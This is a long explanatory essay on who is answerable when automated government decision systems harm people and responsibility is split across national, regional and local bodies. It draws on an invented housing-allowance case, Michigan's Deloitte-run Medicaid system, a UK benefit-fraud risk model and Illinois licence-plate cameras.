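# Who is answerable for AI harms when responsibility is split across levels of government

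## Shared government systems and the problem of many hands

Governments use software called automated decision systems to make or steer official decisions, such as who receives a benefit, whose tax return an inspector opens, or whom the police arrest. Several levels of government often share one system. A national (or federal) government may pay for it or set the rules for its data, a state or region may hold the contract, and a local office may act on its output. The European Union adds a level above its member states. When the system harms someone, officials at each level can often truthfully point to something that another level did. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people or bodies contribute to an outcome that no single one seems responsible. The problem is older than AI, and some of the best-known cases involve software with no machine learning.

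### An invented case

In a hypothetical country, the national welfare ministry pays for a housing allowance and keeps a register in which employers enter every wage payment. A regional government bought the program that checks claims against the register. That makes it the system owner, the public body that holds the contract and can order changes. A town's benefits office is the acting body, because its caseworkers apply the program's output to people's claims.

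The allowance goes to people who earn less than 1,800 a month. A care worker earns 1,500 every four weeks, or thirteen times a year, which averages 1,625 a month, so she qualifies. But two of her paydays fall in October, so the program counts 3,000 for that month and rejects her claim. A caseworker sends her the refusal letter, and she falls behind on her rent.

| Body | What its officials knew | What they could have changed |
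|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Some employers pay every four weeks, and the register lists payments only by date | Add the pay period to the register, or pay for a better program |
| Region | The program compares a single calendar month with the limit | Order the supplier to average several months |
| Town | This woman's payslips show 1,500 every four weeks | Query the refusal, or help her from the town's emergency fund |

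Nobody here broke a rule. The ministry's staff never saw the program's specification, the region's staff tested it on people with monthly salaries, and the caseworker's screen showed only the words "income above limit". If the three offices had pooled their knowledge, they could have predicted the refusal months ahead. In Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, the ethicist Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors describe cases like this, in which no individual could reasonably have foreseen a harm but the group could have by pooling its knowledge. The region could have corrected the error at once for everyone paid every four weeks, but it was the office furthest from them.

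### Blaming the top, blaming everyone

Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that the two usual solutions distort the idea of responsibility.

Some people blame whoever is highest in the chain of authority, even though leaders control their subordinates imperfectly and often had no part in the mistake. Leaders also accept this kind of blame rather easily. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for the people who did contribute often stops there. The national minister could apologise in parliament for the care worker's refusal while the program went on refusing people for the same reason.

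Others blame the whole group, or the organisation and nobody in it. Thompson says that either all the members are then equally blameworthy or all of them have an excuse. The caseworker who wrote to the region to complain is judged the same as the project manager who skipped a test. Thompson doesn't object to fining organisations, but he objects to holding *only* organisations responsible, partly because the consequences fall on individuals anyway and individual officials have to carry out the reforms.

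His own answer is personal responsibility, on two conditions. The official's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the official must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Patrick Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's later book, points out how weak the causal test deliberately is: a person counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for what that person did or failed to do. A weak test catches many people. Most of the work therefore falls on sorting good excuses from bad, which Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, does at some length. Three of the excuses he examines fit the invented case closely:

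- **"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have."** The caseworker could say this, and it is true. But if it excuses her it excuses every colleague in turn, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore adjusts the test: an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present.
- **"I didn't know."** The ministry's officials did not know how the region would use the register. Thompson does not require them to have foreseen this exact error. It is enough that they should have known that errors of this kind were probable.
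- **"I had no choice."** Suppose the region had no money for changes until April. Thompson takes such a plea to mean that the official did not choose the range of options, which leaves the official responsible for the choice within that range. The region could at least have warned the towns.

He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. Dozens of people contributed to a woman losing her allowance, but very few decided which pay patterns to test.

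On this view, responsibility follows a person from one office to the next. Dobel retells Thompson's example of Abe Beame, mayor of New York City during its fiscal crisis. Thompson did not blame Beame for what he had to do as mayor to bring the crisis under control, but did blame him for accounting practices from his earlier years as controller and budget director. This matters wherever officials move between national, regional and local posts.

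Thompson concedes that even after a fair inquiry has given each person the right share of blame, the harm can exceed the sum of the shares. To cover the remainder, he proposes that governments name particular people in advance as overseers, answerable for watching how an organisation is put together and for changing it or recommending changes. He illustrates the need with the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its members chose not to assign individual blame, and they described management failures in phrases such as "information was not shared", so a reader who wanted to redesign the relevant jobs could not tell whose they were. Thompson admits that overseers add still more hands, and that those who know an organisation well enough to judge it tend to depend on friends inside it.

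### Whom to call, and who does the calling

In *Public Accountability* (2005), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, sets out four strategies for an outsider, such as a court, parliament or auditor, who has to decide whom to summon when facing a large public organisation.

An outsider can hold the organisation itself to account. Courts and auditors often prefer this because they don't have to find out which official did what. But the sanction may come too late, the public treasury pays the fine, and organisations do not reliably learn from it. Under the hierarchical strategy, the outsider calls the person at the top to account for everyone below. This makes it clear whom to call, but information reaches the top late and incomplete. Bovens also found a tendency in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands to hold ministers to account only for business they knew about personally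 and could influence.

A collective strategy would make any member answer for the whole. Bovens thinks this is too crude for most purposes. In the fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it mattered whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts or a statistician who merely processed data. He would keep the collective strategy for small bodies that decide together, such as cabinets. Under the remaining strategy, the individual one, each official answers for his or her own contribution. Bovens considers it by far the most adequate morally, and it is close to Thompson's position. But it assumes that officials have real room to act on their own judgement. Rank and peer pressure often take that room away, so he also wants protection for whistle-blowers.

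All four strategies require someone to call others to account. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) includes this role in its definition of accountability, which much of the later literature on algorithms uses. The definition describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Answerability is a plainer word for the actor's side of this relationship.

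This definition of accountability is narrower than ordinary usage. If the region published its program's source code, that would be transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Consulting claimants before buying the program would be participation, because accountability comes after the fact. An ombudsman counts as a forum even without the power to punish, since a critical report can lead parliament to press the minister. Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: voters and their representatives, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, and interest groups. Each judges by its own standards, so a public body may have to answer to several forums that expect different things, which he calls the problem of many eyes. Its critics may still struggle to work out who was responsible, which is the problem of many hands.

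### One agency and several governments

Thompson and Bovens wrote mostly about the problem of many hands within one government. A caseworker, a software manager and a finance officer in the same agency share a superior who can order all three to fix a fault. The ministry, the region and the town have no shared superior who can do this.

Bovens describes democratic government as a chain in which voters delegate power to a parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, with each link accountable to the one before it. A system shared by national, regional and local government involves three of these chains, each leading back to different voters. A member of the national parliament can question the minister about the register, but the region's software manager answers to a regional assembly and the caseworker to a town council. Each of these bodies can examine only one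 part of what happened.

The region and the town also have separate budgets. The region would pay to have the program average several months, but much of the saving, from fewer appeals and emergency payments, would go to the town. This gives the region a reason to put off the repair, whereas within one agency the same arrangement would be a transfer between departments.

The law may also treat local and national bodies differently. Bovens reported in 2005 that Britain, France and the Netherlands accepted criminal liability for local public bodies but not for the organs of the state, while Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted it for both. Under the first approach, a town could be prosecuted for a fault while a ministry that committed the same fault could not. In a civil claim, the care worker may have to choose which government to sue, and possibly in which court, before she knows whose mistake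 it was. Some legal systems reduce this difficulty with joint liability, under which each liable body owes the full compensation.

The town and the ministry also have different legal powers. The town cannot alter a contract it did not sign, and the ministry may have no right to give the town orders. Bovens observed a milder version of this problem when governments handed work to semi-independent agencies. Ministers remained formally answerable to parliament for the agencies' daily performance but had far less power to oversee it, so they had little to offer when members asked questions. A minister may not even be formally answerable for an elected regional government. In a separate article, *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, Bovens considers whether multi-level government needs new forms of accountability.

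One advantage of separate levels of government is that a town council can publicly denounce the region's program without fear of dismissal, whereas a junior department can seldom criticize its own head office that freely.

### Who must explain, who must pay, who can fix it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and focusing only on who must pay compensation misses much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility. For shared systems, it helps to ask three separate questions.

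In the hypothetical case, the town must explain the decision first because it signed the letter. But the caseworker has only three words on a screen to explain it with, and the region and the ministry hold the reasons behind them.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for, stop or undo a harm. Who is liable depends on the country's law. It could be the town because it made the decision, the ministry because it provided the money, or the region because it bought a faulty program.

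The town can help this woman, but only the region can have the program changed, and only the ministry can change the register. Somebody must also look for the other people the program refused, which is part of incident response, the work that follows the discovery of a fault.

One body may owe her compensation while others are able to explain or correct the error. If she sues the town and wins, she gets a remedy, perhaps the missing allowance and something for the late rent, but the program keeps running. A regional inquiry might fully explain the error without compensating her. A court might even order the town to stop the error, which the town has no way to do.

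### What software adds

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to computing. She argued that it is hard to trace a software failure to one person because teams and companies produce most software, and they assemble it from modules that other people wrote. Many hands was one of her four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, as the region's manager would if he called the October refusals a glitch; blaming the computer ("the system refused you"); and ownership without liability, in which a supplier keeps its rights in the software and disclaims the damage. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four and joins her moral account to Bovens's relational one. In the combined account, people whose faulty actions contributed to a harm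 are candidates for the role of actor, and the people they harmed deserve a place in the forum. An accountable actor need not have caused the harm directly. A society may pick someone for their ability to pay, their ability to explain, or their position, such as that of the official who bought the system. Because these grounds differ, the questions of who must explain and who must pay are likely to have different answers.

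Modern software has lengthened the chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes products that depend on several organisations, each controlling its own component while data flows between them. One firm's sensors may feed a second firm's analysis, which feeds a third firm's decision. Each participant can see only part of the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. The ministry's register, the region's program and the town's screen form the same kind of chain, with governments in place of firms.

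The invented program is rule-based. People wrote every step, including the comparison of one month's pay with 1,800, so a programmer who knew about the complaint could find the faulty line quickly. A machine-learning system derives its rule from examples. Suppose the region replaced the program with a model that gave each new claim a risk score, trained on ten years of old claims that officials had marked as correct or overpaid. If officials had often marked four-weekly earners as overpaid, the model could learn to score such people as risky, though nobody wrote a rule about pay periods. Because there would be no faulty line to find, somebody would have to compare error rates across groups of claimants. The contributors would also now include the people who marked the old claims, chose the training data and set the score at which a claim fails.

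The difference can also decide which law applies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The October check infers nothing in the ordinary sense, so it would probably fall outside the Act, while the risk model would fall inside it. Real systems are not always so easy to classify. Cooper and colleagues note that machine learning has replaced some rule-based software, complemented some, and become a component of some. The newest systems, AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, spread responsibility further among model makers, system builders and users. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's disclosure duties do not solve this problem.

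### Is the gap a choice?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that governments can adopt AI without responsibility dissipating. They use "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility dissipates when a bureaucracy uses AI whose moral status is disputed, and they attribute these sinks to design decisions in both the technology and the institution that uses it.

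Schmitz and Bryson start from the purpose of a bureaucracy. Officials give up much of their discretion and in return carry little blame, provided that they follow the rules and that lines of responsibility run up to elected representatives. Those lines work because people want promotion and fear prison. Schmitz and Bryson argue that an AI system can have no place in them, and that it is, like forms, files and procedures, a means through which responsible people act. So when responsibility goes missing, the cause is an arrangement that someone built. They also warn that belief in unaccountable AI can fulfil itself, because officials who expect no records may buy systems that keep none. They would allow AI in public bodies if clear and just lines of human accountability remain, if the staff who use a system can check that it works correctly, and if it does not weaken the bureaucracy's legitimacy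 or its long-term stewardship.

The invented case partly supports Schmitz and Bryson's argument. It involves no AI, yet responsibility was lost through a screen with three words on it and a contract that gave towns no way to report errors, both of which people could have designed differently. But the argument is conceptual and fits a single bureaucracy better than a shared system. The ministry, the region and the town could each be clearly accountable to its own elected representatives, and still none would be accountable for the care worker's refusal. Schmitz and Bryson's second condition is also hard to meet when staff cannot see past the accountability horizon. They acknowledge that general-purpose systems from a few global providers make it harder to think of AI as a tool.

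Thompson's work suggests that an organisation's design is itself usually the product of many decisions, and failures to decide, by different people over a long time. Knowledge of a defect and the power to fix it may have belonged to different people. Calling a gap a design choice therefore does not identify who made the choice, but it does show that people should ask next time for a named overseer with the task in writing. Within one agency, the chief can appoint that person. For the care worker's allowance, the appointment would require an agreement among three governments or a law that binds all of them, and whoever drafted it would first have to establish which government pays for the system, which holds the contract and which runs it from day to day.

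## Who pays for, buys and runs the system

The federal government and the states jointly run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for roughly 67 million Americans with low incomes or disabilities. Federal law sets the framework for who qualifies, and each state decides individual applications, usually with software that it hires a contractor to build. The federal government pays for most of this software, the state owns it, and caseworkers rely on it. Michigan's system, Bridges, also handles food aid, child care subsidies and several smaller programmes.

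Bridges and similar systems in other states apply coded rules. State officials and contractors translate policy choices into computer code, according to KFF Health News' 2024 investigation, *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*. A federal judge who examined Tennessee's system in a class action described "a series of business rules converted into an algorithm". When such a system wrongly refuses someone, the cause is a badly written rule, missing data or a caseworker's mistake.

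### Four parties to one decision

Under Medicaid's matching system, the federal government adds its own money to what each state spends, including on software. States sign the contracts and manage the updates with the companies, while the federal government pays most of the bill, as Liss and Pradhan reported in *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (2026). Congress can also change the rules and leave states to update the software, as it did in a 2025 law that introduced work requirements.

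Michigan's Department of Health and Human Services holds the Bridges contract and signs the letters that tell people whether they qualify, so it is both system owner and acting body. In the invented housing allowance, a region and a town split those roles. An applicant refused in Michigan at least knows which government made the decision, though she cannot see how the department divides the work with its contractor.

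That contractor is Deloitte, a global consulting firm. Since 2006, its contracts have made it responsible for developing, implementing, maintaining, operating and enhancing the Michigan system. At least 25 states have hired the firm to build or run systems of this kind.

Caseworkers come last in the chain. Each handled an average of 714 cases in fiscal year 2010, up from 320 in 2002, according to the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Michigan Dept of Health and Human Services releases FY 2010 annual report* (2010). In a 160-hour month, that leaves about 13 minutes per case. The figure is old and comes from a year of record caseloads, but it helps explain why a state would want software to make most of the decisions, and why few caseworkers would have time to question them.

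Colorado adds a local level, because county offices process the paperwork. Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024), a filing by three advocacy groups, describes an 81-year-old veteran in Jefferson County who relied on a Medicaid programme to cover his Medicare costs. He returned his renewal papers in April 2024 and again in June. The county was short of staff and had not processed them by the end of June, when the state's system automatically ended his coverage. He got it back in August. Federal guidance requires states to keep covering people who have returned their papers until someone has decided the case, but the system ended his coverage before the county had decided his. The county was late processing the papers, the state owned the system, and Deloitte maintained it.

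### Marie Noon's application

Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, has a rare form of inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medications a day. She could not work for eight years and has since gone back. After losing her private insurance, she applied in August 2025 for Medicaid through Freedom to Work, a programme for disabled adults who have jobs. KFF Health News reported her case in *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, published in July 2026.

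The department refused her in September. Its notice cited incorrect income information and stated that she was not disabled. Wrongly recording someone as not disabled can make her income figure wrong, because Medicaid counts only half of what some disabled people earn. Under that rule, someone who earns $3,000 a month has a countable income of $1,500 if Bridges records her as disabled and $3,000 if it does not.

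Noon said that when she phoned for help, state workers "didn't know anything about" Freedom to Work. She paid hundreds of dollars for her prescriptions, and her doctor agreed to see her less often to keep the bills down. Anastassia Kolosova, a supervising attorney at the advocacy organisation Disability Rights Michigan, helped her contest the refusal. The state approved her in January 2026, five months after she applied.

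Based on the paperwork, Kolosova thinks that Bridges failed to identify Noon as disabled, although the state already had the information it needed. Neither the department nor Deloitte would answer detailed questions about the case, and Kolosova has been unable to get a meeting with state officials about the underlying problem. The public therefore does not know whether someone wrote a rule badly, a record of Noon's disability failed to load, or a worker left a field blank. The cause affects who is to blame, since a blank field would be the department's mistake and a faulty rule might be Deloitte's.

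### Disabled people in a family-planning plan

An earlier problem affected disabled people who already had full Medicaid. Michigan's Plan First is a limited form of Medicaid that covers only services such as birth control and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. In September 2024 Malcolm Kletke, a lobbyist for mental health providers, wrote to Amy Epkey, a senior deputy director of the department. He said people who had "long received Medicaid due to their disability" were ending up in Plan First automatically and losing services essential to their recovery.

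The department sent Deloitte a change request, and the fix took effect in January 2025. Bridges can no longer approve Plan First until it has evaluated every other kind of coverage. Four months is fairly quick for this kind of work. Upturn and its partners collected cases in which Kentucky waited from September 2023 to April 2024 for a change to its Deloitte-run system, and Georgia waited nearly two years for a change to its own.

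The department took much longer to explain the problem than to fix it. It denied any problem with Plan First until KFF Health News reporters showed it Kletke's email, which they had obtained through a public records request. In April 2026 it acknowledged making changes to "address concerns raised by advocates", but said these were "not to correct system errors". The department may have meant that the code had followed its specification, but in that case the specification was wrong, and the department was responsible for it.

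Nobody has published a count of the people who were put in the wrong plan. Enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over roughly four years. Robert Sheehan, who then led the state's mental health association, found this unusual, because people generally leave that category only when they die or recover from a temporary disability. The department attributes the fall to several causes, including the renewals that resumed after the pandemic. Many people lost Medicaid in those renewals for other reasons, so the 10% fall does not measure the fault's effect.

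### What each side said

| Who | Is there a general fault? | Who is responsible for the system? |
|---|---|---|
| The department (spokesperson Lynn Sutfin) | It "is not aware of any widespread or systemic issues" in how Bridges handles disability | The state can now operate and maintain Bridges independently |
| Deloitte (spokesperson Karen Walsh, executive Kenneth Smith) | It found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people | States own the systems, specify them and direct their operation |
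| Disability Rights Michigan (Anastassia Kolosova) | It gets perhaps two or three calls a month about Freedom to Work denials, and the number is growing | The software should work without relying on individual caseworkers to catch mistakes |

These statements are compatible. A faulty rule could refuse everyone in one small category and still produce only a few calls a month, which few people would describe as "widespread" or "routine". The calls are also weak evidence, because some callers may have been correctly refused and many people who were wrongly refused never ring a lawyer. The department could settle the matter by checking its own records for how many disabled workers applied and how many of them Bridges rejected for excess income.

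The Arc of Oakland County, a Michigan disability group, described a related pattern to reporters in 2024. It said nearly every caller had once received Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled, and had since moved to a different disability benefit. The group said these callers should have kept Medicaid under a special category. Upturn and its partners point out that the Tennessee judge found similar failures in that state's Deloitte-built system. They had reason to stress the resemblance because they wanted the Federal Trade Commission to act against Deloitte, but the judge made the Tennessee finding after a trial.

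At a hearing over one household's food aid and medical assistance (State of Michigan, 2010), the department conceded on the record that the Bridges computer had made an error in both benefits, so the administrative law judge had nothing to determine. The concession concerned only that household, and a judge in such a case does not have to ask who else the same error affected.

Smith told KFF Health News in 2024, "They're not Deloitte systems." That is correct about ownership, but it fits less easily with how Deloitte sells its work. In its bid documents, Deloitte called itself "the ideal vendor" for Bridges and said that Michigan benefits from its expertise on similar systems in 31 other states. Yet Deloitte's project manager for Florida testified in a federal trial that he dealt only with Florida's project and did not know the specifics of how other states produce their notices. Tennessee's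 system began as a copy of the framework and basic rules that Deloitte had built for Georgia, so a flaw could spread from one state to another more easily than a repair. Deloitte can fairly reply that each state sets its own specifications, and that a repair for one may not suit another.

### Contracts and dependence

Deloitte's contracts for the Michigan system have totaled roughly $768 million since 2006. The first was worth about $70 million. In 2010 the state's auditor general reported that its cost had grown by $50 million, or 71%. The cost eventually reached $124.1 million. The latest contract is worth $197.4 million and runs until 2030. The firm's contracts in other states range from $345 million in Arkansas to $1.12 billion over ten years in Tennessee.

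The 2010 audit, as KFF Health News reports it, explains part of that growth. The auditor found that the state agencies "did not provide effective project administration" and had not ensured that Michigan could "independently maintain and operate Bridges". The contractor had not transferred its knowledge and skills to state officials. He correctly expected that keeping the contractor would add significant costs.

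An owner that depends on its contractor can still legally order a change, but it needs the contractor to tell it what is wrong and how long a repair will take. Sutfin says the state can now run Bridges without help, but the public has little evidence to check this against. The state has kept Deloitte under contract and gave it the Plan First repair. By August 2022, one Bridges contract had reached its 29th change notice, which mentioned an audit. Liss asked the department for a copy of the audit in a public records request, *Audit findings*, which closed with no matching documents.

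Colorado's records show that its main contract with Deloitte covers maintenance and operation, and that the state has regularly bought tens of thousands of extra "enhancement" hours to get changes made. In 2024 the state had a backlog of 57 projects, which Deloitte estimated would take 175,000 to 250,000 hours over two years. Jamie Perkins, a Colorado official who reportedly quit over the firm's refusal to fix faulty notices, called this "a really perverse reward system", because the state pays Deloitte to fix problems that Deloitte caused.

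A state can win concessions from its vendor without fixing the problem. In 2020 auditors found errors in 67% of a sample of Colorado's Medicaid notices. One notice, dated December 2019, asked for a reply by September 2011. Kim Bimestefer, the state's top Medicaid official, told legislators that she could not simply ask them for money to fix the errors and had to "hold the vendor accountable". The state renegotiated with the vendor, Deloitte, which credited it with $5 million towards additional work. But in 2023 auditors found problems in 90% of the notices they sampled. Responsibility for the notices was divided, since the state supplied the standard text and Deloitte's software filled in the dates and reasons. County caseworkers could not edit the standard messages, even when they could see that a letter contradicted itself.

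Federal cost-sharing probably weakens the pressure on everyone to avoid bad contracts. A state pays only part of the cost of a bad contract, and the federal government pays the rest without having negotiated it. Bimestefer's reluctance to go back to her legislature suggests that the state's share is still a burden.

Any state or local body that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year must have a "single audit" of whether it followed the rules. Michigan spent $37.1 billion of federal money in the year to September 2025, including $20 billion on Medicaid, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *State of Michigan Single Audit* (2026). The auditor has recommended for 18 years in a row that the state consider eligibility documents properly and make sure that Bridges holds the right end dates for people's coverage. A similar finding on child care subsidies has recurred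 for 21 years, and findings about who has access to Bridges and about its data exchanges with other systems have recurred for 15 years.

These findings do not explain what happened to Noon. The child care finding is older than Deloitte's first contract, so the state was handling documents badly before it had Bridges. Auditors also report how much spending may have broken the rules, about $12.4 million for Medicaid in the latest Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *State of Michigan Single Audit Report* (2026). A wrongful refusal involves no spending, so it would not add to that total.

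### A national model and local investigators

The United Kingdom divides the work differently for housing benefit, a payment towards rent. The national Department for Work and Pensions runs a model that scores existing claims by how likely the payment is to be wrong, and sends the high-scoring ones to the local councils that pay the benefit. Council staff then ask the claimant for evidence, such as payslips and bank statements, and correct the payment if necessary. Unlike Bridges, the model is predictive, using characteristics such as the claimant's age and number of children to choose whom to check. A person at the council decides what the claimant should get.

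In June 2024 the Guardian reported figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained under freedom of information law. Over three years, about two-thirds of the claims that the model marked as high-risk turned out to be legitimate, and more than 200,000 people faced an investigation as a result. Reviewers found an error in 34% to 37% of flagged claims each year, whereas a pilot had led the department to expect 64%. Checking the legitimate claims cost about £4.4 million.

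Two-thirds is a share of flagged claims, so it does not show how many of all claimants the model wrongly flagged. Finding an error in one review out of three may also be better than choosing claims at random, depending on how common errors are among all housing benefit claims. Unlike Bridges, a flag does not itself end the benefit, but the claimant must send documents and risks losing money if they do not arrive.

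The department gave the newspaper no explanation, because a general election campaign was under way. Councils could not have explained the flags either. Their staff wrote the letters and made the calls, but the department had chosen the model and decided how to use it. A claimant could complain to the council about a miscalculated benefit and get it corrected, but to find out why she had been flagged, she would have to ask the department, which had never contacted her.

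### How cities and councils acquire AI

Local governments often acquire AI with much less paperwork than Michigan, which has a contract that people can ask to see. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They defined AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which can include rule-based software. Five of the seven cities could not develop their own AI.

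In a full purchase, a city publishes its requirements, scores the bids and negotiates a contract, which some cities also put before the city council. Many AI tools never go through this process. An employee may be able to buy a tool below a certain price with a city purchasing card, and other tools are free or donated. The vendor's standard terms then apply. Some cities also "piggyback" on a contract that a vendor has already signed with another government, often without renegotiating it. When a city doesn't renegotiate, it has no say in what the vendor must disclose or repair, and the government that negotiated the contract has no duty to that city's residents.

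Even a full purchase may leave a city with little control. Cities had to sign contracts before they could use the systems, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. One city found that its contract allowed five support calls. Vendors refused to share accuracy figures for different demographic groups or to let cities opt out of new AI features. One IT director used her authority under city policy to reject a product because the vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary". In cities where the AI reviewers had no such authority, purchases went ahead anyway.

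The cities also disagreed on who should check a system after purchase. One department wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked, but the vendor provided neither evaluations nor advice, so the staff devised their own measures. Seven interviewees thought vendors should do this monitoring, although vendors have little reason to publish bad results about their own products.

*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulties in British councils, based on interviews with 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists in mid-2025. Its case study was support for children with special educational needs, where councils have strict legal duties but central government offers mostly general principles on AI. Interviewees spoke of a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability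 to act. One said that a council's suppliers took feedback but did not necessarily act on it in time. Another said that best practice was only for councils "with a certain amount of capacity".

Some staff use AI tools that their council did not buy. One participant reported that over a thousand users a month went to ChatGPT from a council's network, and others described colleagues pasting sensitive case notes into public tools. These tools have an acting body but no system owner. Approved tools also make mistakes. A social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment noticed that the summary described something completely different. If she had not read it, the person concerned might have received the wrong care plan.

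Interviews like these are good evidence that a practice exists and of how it works, but they cannot establish how common it is. One official who has piggybacked on another city's contract is enough to show that the route exists, and Johnson and colleagues also checked what they heard against the cities' purchasing handbooks and policies. They conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside a formal process, but they did not count purchases. They found their interviewees through personal contacts and introductions, which skewed the sample towards large cities, and they spoke to no vendors. Lyu and colleagues call their own findings "illustrative rather than representative". They also report one figure inconsistently, first giving 95% as the share of councils using or exploring generative AI and later as the share of local staff using AI.

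Both groups of interviewees complained of weak bargaining power, in different countries and with different suppliers, which makes the complaint more credible. Colorado's experience suggests that size alone does not solve the problem, because the state had trouble getting the right dates printed on letters despite having a contract worth $354.4 million.

### Does the level of government matter?

Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared 30 cases of government AI use, ten each at federal, state and municipal level. He concludes that federal agencies mostly use AI for control, such as border checks and tax enforcement, while cities mostly use it to support services and states do both. If this pattern holds, one could predict where particular harms would arise.

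The pattern is clearest for cities, where Dedyaev classes eight of the ten cases as support. At the federal level he classes five cases as control (including the postal service's mail sorting), four as support and one as mixed. The state group is harder to interpret. Two of its ten entries are laws, in Colorado and Texas, two are county projects to prevent homelessness, and one is a facial recognition scheme run by a downtown development authority. Moving the local projects to the municipal group would change the comparison. Dedyaev says he chose the cases to identify patterns and did not aim for a representative sample, so the comparison can suggest a hypothesis about levels of government but cannot test one.

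His method also assigns each system to a single level of government. It counts Illinois's use of algorithms to assign Medicaid patients to care organisations as a state case, although Medicaid is a joint federal and state programme. It would count Bridges as a state case too, and the comparison would leave out the federal government, which writes the rules and pays most of the bill.

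## Data rules made at one level and applied at another

Levels of government share data as well as software. The British housing benefit model sends scores from a national department down to councils, and in other systems local records go up to national agencies or across to another region. Usually one body permits the collection of personal data, one holds it, one shares it, and one reuses it for a decision. A different government may control each step, with its own law and inspectors. A rule that protects people when their data is collected may therefore not bind the body that reuses it.

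### Licence-plate cameras in Illinois

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplies cameras that photograph every passing vehicle. More than 7,000 law enforcement agencies use them, including over 500 in Illinois, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Flock’s controversial license plate readers*. Machine-learning software identifies the plate, the model and details such as dents and bumper stickers in each photograph. The rest of the system is an ordinary database, and the dispute in Illinois is mostly about who may search it and why.

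A town or college signs the contract, sometimes with outside money. State grants to fight retail crime paid for many of the Illinois cameras, Unraveled Press' *Eyes on the heartland* reported. The local agency owns the records, according to the Atlanta station WSB-TV, but Flock stores them and owns the cameras.

| Step | Who decides | Whose rules apply | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The town or college that signs the contract | Local policy and the contract | The town council or college board |
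| Holding | Flock stores the records and the town owns them | The contract, including its deletion period | The town, from its search logs |
| Sharing | The town, through its settings, and Flock, through its software | Illinois law | The state, if it asks for the records |
| Reuse | A police officer or federal agent elsewhere | That officer's state law, or federal law | That officer's superiors and courts |

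The Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, which took effect in January 2024, restricts the sharing of plate reader data. It bars anyone who owns or operates a plate reader from sharing the data "to any state or local jurisdiction" for investigating people over their immigration status or over lawful reproductive health care. Before an Illinois agency shares data with an agency in another state, it must get a written declaration that the other agency will respect these limits. The statutory section does not mention federal agencies, assign an inspector or set a penalty.

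In June 2025 Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias, who had promoted the law, announced that police in the suburb of Mount Prospect had shared data with a Texas sheriff. The sheriff was looking for a woman whose family was worried because she had ended a pregnancy herself. Giannoulias ordered Flock to block outside searches about abortion and immigration and began an audit of 12 local agencies.

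The audit revealed that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, search Illinois cameras under a pilot programme. Giannoulias's office said that Flock's leadership had not known about the pilot, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. Giannoulias called the access "a clear violation of the state law" and told the company to end it.

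In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), admitted that the company had run pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, a federal investigative agency, to combat human trafficking and fentanyl. He conceded that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users. The company paused the pilots and removed federal users from its statewide and nationwide searches. But it rejected Giannoulias's legal conclusion, Adams (2025) reported in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*. A Flock representative told the Illinois Times that CBP might have used the data for trafficking cases or another purpose besides civil immigration enforcement.

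The company had an arguable case. According to *Giannoulias* (Miller, 2025), a post on the politics site Capitol Fax, the audit established that CBP had access, but the Associated Press noted that Giannoulias had not said the agency was looking for immigration information. The Illinois ban depends on the purpose of the search, and its wording covers state and local recipients. A court might still read it more broadly, since giving a federal agency access defeats the law's evident aim. But the section sets no penalty, so the state had little to gain from suing.

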